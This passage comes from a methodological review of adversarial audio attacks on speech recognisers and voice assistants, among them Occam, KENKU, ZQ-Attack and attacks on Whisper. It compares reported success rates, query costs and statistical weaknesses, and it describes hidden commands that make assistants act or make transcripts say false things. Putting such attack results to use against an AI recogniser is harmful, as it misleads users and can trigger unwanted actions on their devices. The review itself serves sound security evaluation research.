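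Confirmation doesn't help when the text is the product, as with captions or records of phone calls. A person checking the transcript won't always notice the errors. In one example in *TransferBreaker*, an attack on Whisper turned a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late into a subtitle credit that thanked people for watching. The text was fluent, so a reader without the recording might not realise that the recogniser had replaced the sentence.

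Comparing transcripts from two recognisers can help both assistants and APIs detect attacks. This method detected nearly all of CommanderGabble's recordings, but it would probably detect fewer of ZQ-Attack's, which work on four recognisers.

### How providers respond

Public information about how providers respond to these attacks comes mostly from the researchers who report them. Google took EvilHarmony much more seriously than Microsoft did, and both views are defensible. At the API, the attack only causes a wrong transcript. It doesn't break into the provider's computers or expose other customers' data. The damage occurs in products that act on the transcript, and Google makes such products.

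Researchers have also seen adversarial audio stop working without an explanation from the provider. This happened to the Devil's Whisper songs on Siri and to some of ALIF's recordings on iFlytek. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies fixed the problem deliberately or replaced the recogniser for other reasons. Even an accidental fix forces the attacker to make new recordings, but it doesn't assure customers that the next version of the recogniser will resist adversarial audio.

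## How far the reported results can be compared

Researchers report success rates at or near 100% for many of these attacks, but they tested different systems in different years and counted successes in different ways. The table gives the main result for each attack. NI-Occam's result is for audio played over the air, and the others are for audio sent over the line. In the date column, "by" before a year means that the test date is unclear and the year is that of publication. A hidden command is a recording that the recogniser should transcribe but people shouldn't understand. A dash means that SNR isn't a suitable measure for the attack or that there is no comparable average.

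| Attack | Kind | Feedback used | Queries | Targets | Date | Success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | targeted | character probabilities | about 300,000 | DeepSpeech | by 2018 | 35 of 100 recordings | about 9 dB |
| Hidden voice attack | hidden command | transcript | under 10 on proprietary systems | 12 speech and speaker systems | by 2019 | every phrase tested | – |
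| Kenansville | untargeted | transcript | up to 15 | 5 recognisers | by 2019 | at least 85% of 1,000 words | – |
| Devil's Whisper | targeted | transcript and scores | about 1,500 per ten commands, plus crafting | 5 API models | Oct 2019 | 44 of 50 commands | 9.4–13.4 dB |
| CommanderGabble | hidden command | transcript | varies | 4 APIs | by 2021 | 90% of recordings | – |
| Occam | targeted | transcript | 30,000 (10,000 on Google) | 5 APIs | by 2021 | 50 of 50 recordings | 14.4 dB |
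| NI-Occam | targeted | none | 0 | 5 voice assistants | by 2021 | 26 of 50 commands, within three plays | 9.7 dB |
| TAINT | targeted | transcript | up to 1,500 | 4 APIs, through 5 call programs | by 2022 | all ten commands in each combination | 10.5–16.7 dB |
| PhantomSound | targeted | transcript | about 1,500 | commercial APIs | by 2023 | 68% of cases | – |
| KENKU | targeted | transcript, for tuning | a few | 5 APIs | by 2023 | 50 of 50 commands | 12.0 dB |
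| TSMAE | untargeted | transcript | up to 50 | DeepSpeech | by 2024 | 100% of recordings | – |
| ALIF | hidden command | transcript | about 350 (ten attempts) | 4 APIs | by 2024 | 46 of 48 cases | – |
| ZQ-Attack | targeted | none | 0 | 4 APIs | by 2024 | 40 of 40 commands | 21.9 dB |
| Feature attack | untargeted | none | 0 | local recognisers | by 2026 | word error rate of 40–53% | – |

The attacks can't be ranked by the success column because they have different goals and starting points. Kenansville succeeds if the service gets a word wrong, while ZQ-Attack has to make the service recognize an exact command. Occam and TAINT score 100% because they start from a command the service already recognizes.

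### What counts as a success

Devil's Whisper counted an attack on a command as successful if at least one recording worked. Zheng and colleagues reran the attack and counted the share of recordings that worked, which is one reason they got only 54%.

Over the air, the result also depends on how often the researchers may play a recording. Suppose a recording works on 10% of plays, and each play is independent of the others. Its chance of counting as a success varies enormously with the rule:

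| Rule | Attack that used it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a single play | | 10% |
| Works at least once in three plays | NI-Occam | 27% |
| Works at least once in ten plays | ALIF, on voice assistants | 65% |
| Works at least twice in 30 plays | Devil's Whisper | 82% |
| At least one of ten such recordings works within three plays | ZQ-Attack | 96% |

The calculation shows only how lenient the rules are. The real recordings were better than it assumes. Chen and colleagues report that 38 of their 50 commands worked on more than a third of plays, and about two-thirds of ZQ-Attack's recordings worked within three plays.

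Repeated plays of the same recording aren't fully independent. When Zheng and colleagues played NI-Occam's recordings up to 30 times, the success rate stopped rising at 70% after about 17 plays. If every recording had some fixed chance of working on each play, the rate would have kept climbing towards 100%, so some recordings probably never work on a given device.

These rules can distort comparisons between papers. Cheng and colleagues report an average success rate of 69.2% for ALIF on Amazon Echo and Cortana, and describe NI-Occam's 50% as lower. The 50% matches the average that Zheng and colleagues published for the same two assistants. But ALIF had up to ten plays and NI-Occam had three, so the difference may come from the number of plays allowed.

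The overview tables in the papers add to the confusion, because they mix original results with reruns:

| Result | Original study | Overview by Zheng and colleagues | Overview by Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper, over the line | 44 of 50 commands | about 50% | about 60% |
| Devil's Whisper, over the air | 49 of 50 commands | under 100% | about 50% |
| KENKU, over the line | 50 of 50 commands | | about 70% |
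| KENKU, over the air | 60% at 10 centimetres | | about 80% |
| Occam, queries | 30,000 in most tests | about 30,000 | about 10,000 |

Fang and colleagues' figures for KENKU match their own reruns, in which 27 of 40 commands worked over the line and 16 of 20 over the air. Their query count for Occam conflicts with the 30,000 in their main comparison. The overview alone gives a poor idea of what the original studies found.

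### What SNR leaves out

SNR is useful for comparing attacks that add sound to the same kind of carrier, but it is a poor measure of other changes. Halving a song's amplitude, for example, gives an SNR of 6 dB, because the difference from the original has a quarter of the original's power. The changes in Occam's recordings were very noticeable at that SNR, but a listener would notice only that the song was quieter.

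The table gives no SNR for the attacks that change speed or remove frequencies. Removing weak frequencies can leave a fairly high SNR and still make speech sound worse, because SNR doesn't measure whether the missing parts mattered to the listener.

Listening tests allow better comparison, but the attacks have different aims. Kenansville and the feature attack are meant to leave speech understandable, so they require listeners to make few errors, while CommanderGabble and ALIF require them to make many. A listener word error rate of 5.47% is therefore a good result for the feature attack, and 80% is a good result for ALIF.

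Average SNRs also tend to favour attacks that fail on difficult commands, because papers usually average only the recordings that worked. Suppose attack A succeeds on five easy commands at 20 dB and fails on five hard ones. Attack B succeeds on the easy commands at 22 dB and on the hard ones at 12 dB. B is better on every command, but its average is 17 dB and A's is 20 dB.

### Ten successes in ten trials

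A score of 10/10 leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^n$. An exact two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its lower limit solves

$$p^n = 0.025.$$

For ten trials, this gives $p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$. An attack with a true success rate of 69% would score 10/10 about once in 40 tests. The lower limit rises with the number of trials:

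| Result | Lower limit of the interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 40 of 40 | 91% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% |

The row for 50 trials applies to *IO-RAE* (2026), which presents a reversible alteration for protecting private speech. The researchers altered 50 recordings that Google's API had transcribed correctly, and the API failed on all of them. When they removed the alteration, Google recognised the speech again. Success in 50 of 50 trials is stronger statistical evidence than 10 of 10, but the attack was untargeted, which is easier.

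Small samples make modest differences in success rate almost meaningless. NI-Occam worked for six of ten commands on Siri and four of ten on Google Assistant. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 88% and 12% to 74%, so the results don't show that Siri was easier to attack. Ten trials can still be enough to show a larger difference. KENKU succeeded with all ten commands on Alibaba in its original test and with none a year later. These two intervals don't overlap, so either Alibaba's service or the way the researchers ran the attack had probably changed.

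Pooling results from several services adds less information when the services succeed and fail on the same commands. In the NI-Occam test, "call my wife", "play music" and "turn off the light" worked on all five voice assistants, while "take a picture" and "make it warmer" failed on all five. Half of the 50 results came from these commands, for which the choice of assistant made no difference. Treating all 50 as independent trials gives a confidence interval for the success rate of 37% to 66%, which is too narrow. Zheng and colleagues and Fang and colleagues also used the same ten commands in their main tests, so the later study provides little evidence about how the attacks would do on other phrases. Both groups' tests on larger sets of commands are more informative.

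The intervals apply only if the trials could have failed. Occam's search guaranteed its 50 successes in 50 trials, so they can't be used to estimate a true success rate.

### Recordings and attacks that stopped working

A result on a commercial service applies to the version running on the day of the test. Seven of the Devil's Whisper recordings worked on Siri in January 2019, but Chen and colleagues found that they failed from July 2019 onward. To investigate, they played Siri eight songs, each mixed with an ordinary synthesised command, and it recognised the command in only one. They inferred that Apple might have updated Siri to ignore speech with music in the background.

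If Apple did make such a change, it stopped a set of recordings from working, but it either didn't last or wasn't very thorough. Zheng and colleagues later mixed ten commands into songs at an SNR of 7 dB, and Siri on an iPhone 11 accepted five of them. It also accepted six of NI-Occam's ten commands. ZQ-Attack then succeeded with all ten commands on an iPhone 13.

FakeBob, the attack on speaker recognition, did even worse when other researchers tested it. According to Zheng and colleagues, its inventors had reported a 100% success rate against a commercial service called Talentedsoft. The retest used 200 recordings for each of four tasks:

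| Task | Successful recordings |
|---|---|
| Microsoft speaker identification, targeted | 0 of 200 |
| Microsoft speaker verification | 0 of 200 |
| Jingdong speaker verification | 2 of 200 |
| Microsoft speaker identification, untargeted | 2 of 200 |

Only four of FakeBob's 800 recordings worked. The paper's text gives a success rate of 1%, but the average in its table is 0.5%. The samples are large enough to rule out bad luck, since the exact 95% interval for 0 of 200 has an upper limit of 1.8%. The few successful recordings averaged 35 dB on Jingdong and 40 dB on Microsoft, so the alterations were very weak.

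The suspected upgrade at Microsoft is a plausible cause of FakeBob's failure there, because the FakeBob paper had reported better results, but it can't explain the failure on Jingdong's service. FakeBob also needs detailed scores, which neither company provided. The retest shows that FakeBob failed on these services, but only part of that failure can be due to the attack's age.

Some recordings remain effective for longer. Over three and a half months, the number of ALIF's recordings that succeeded fell by between zero and about a quarter, depending on the service.

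### Reruns on newer recognisers

Independent researchers could settle some of these questions by rerunning the older attacks on current services. Fang and colleagues reran Occam, NI-Occam and KENKU, but five of the nine had also co-written the paper on Occam and NI-Occam. Chen and colleagues thank two members of another research group for their efforts to reproduce Devil's Whisper, but the acknowledgement doesn't give the outcome.

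In 2026, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues independently reran SMACK on Whisper as a comparison for GATAS. SMACK is a black-box attack that alters the prosody of speech, such as its rhythm and intonation. It was designed for older recognisers and for targeted attacks, so they used an untargeted version, which succeeded every time but badly degraded the audio. GATAS would rank last by success rate alone, at 98%, but listeners rated its technical quality at 4.81, compared with 4.92 for unaltered speech and between 1.24 and 3.73 for the three other attacks in the comparison.

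Even a fair test on one recogniser may not predict the order on another. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares six attacks on the same English recordings, using Whisper-small with and without adversarial training. The figures are word error rates:

| Attack | Ordinary Whisper-small | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 6.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2% |
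| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.5% | 9.4% |

Muting Whisper falls from first place to last, barely more harmful than no attack (5.7%), and the feature attack rises from fourth to first. Cox and Bunzel (2025) make a similar point about image recognition in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They argue that a single evaluation can't capture the full risk, because a model's robustness varies with the type of attack and the size of the alteration. They recommend computing attacks on both surrogates that resemble the target and surrogates that don't.

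The six attacks in the Whisper comparison include none from the older work on cloud services. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tests current commercial services, including iFlytek, ByteDance's Doubao and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, but with a new attack. No one seems to have independently rerun Occam, TAINT, PhantomSound or ALIF on current commercial services, so their published success rates are a poor guide to how well they would work today.

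### What the queries cost

Query counts are easier to compare if every query has the same length. At five seconds each, Occam's 30,000 queries contain 150,000 seconds of audio, or about 42 hours. An attack with 1,500 queries sends about two hours. The table uses the Google price on which PhantomSound's inventors based their 2023 estimate, $0.024 per minute:

| Queries of five seconds | Audio | Cost at $0.024 per minute |
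|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (Occam) | 41.7 hours | $60.00 |
| 1,500 (TAINT or PhantomSound) | 2.1 hours | $3.00 |
| 350 (ALIF, ten attempts) | 29 minutes | $0.70 |
| 15 (Kenansville) | 75 seconds | $0.03 |

Google's current price may be different. At any price per minute, 30,000 queries cost as much as 2,500 minutes of audio, and 1,500 queries cost as much as 125 minutes. A service that rounds short recordings up to a minimum length would charge more.

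Real queries also differ in length. The queries for Devil's Whisper were about five times as long as TAINT's, but they served ten commands, so they cost less per command at this price.

The cost of one recording wouldn't deter a determined attacker, but researchers need many recordings. At 30,000 queries per recording, a test of Occam with ten commands on five services would cost about $3,000, and one with 100 commands would cost $30,000. This may help to explain the small samples, but it justifies them less for attacks such as ZQ-Attack, which need queries only to check the finished recordings.

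Query counts can also be a poor measure of total cost. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues found that GATAS and SMACK cost almost the same per successful recording, although one sent nearly 17 times as many queries as the other.

### From the laboratory to actual harm

A hidden command causes harm only if the audio reaches a device, the device acts on it, and nobody intervenes in time. Most of the experiments test only whether the recogniser returns the intended words, or whether a nearby device responds in a quiet room. Zheng and colleagues also tested NI-Occam in a noisy café, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres away. The success rate was 20% on both Siri and the Echo, compared with 60% on Siri and 40% on the Echo at 15 centimetres in the laboratory.

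Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over a radio channel and broadcast a song containing "Okay Google, navigate to my home", which would change the route on listening drivers' phones. They warn that this would seriously endanger drivers and passengers. But the command would presumably send each driver to their own home, which is more a nuisance than a serious danger. In one of the paper's tests, the command worked on four of ten plays with the loudspeaker no more than 15 centimetres from the phone.

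The studies in the comparison table describe experiments and hypothetical scenarios, but no confirmed case of misuse outside research. They weren't designed to look for one, so they don't show that misuse has never happened. Misuse could also be hard to detect, because a wrong transcript looks like an ordinary recognition error, and a dissident who hid a phone call from a government's recogniser would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

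Criminals may also have little need for adversarial audio if nobody is around to hear the plain command. When Chen and colleagues played eight ordinary synthesised commands to voice assistants, all 80 plays worked, compared with 46 of 80 for the adversarial versions.
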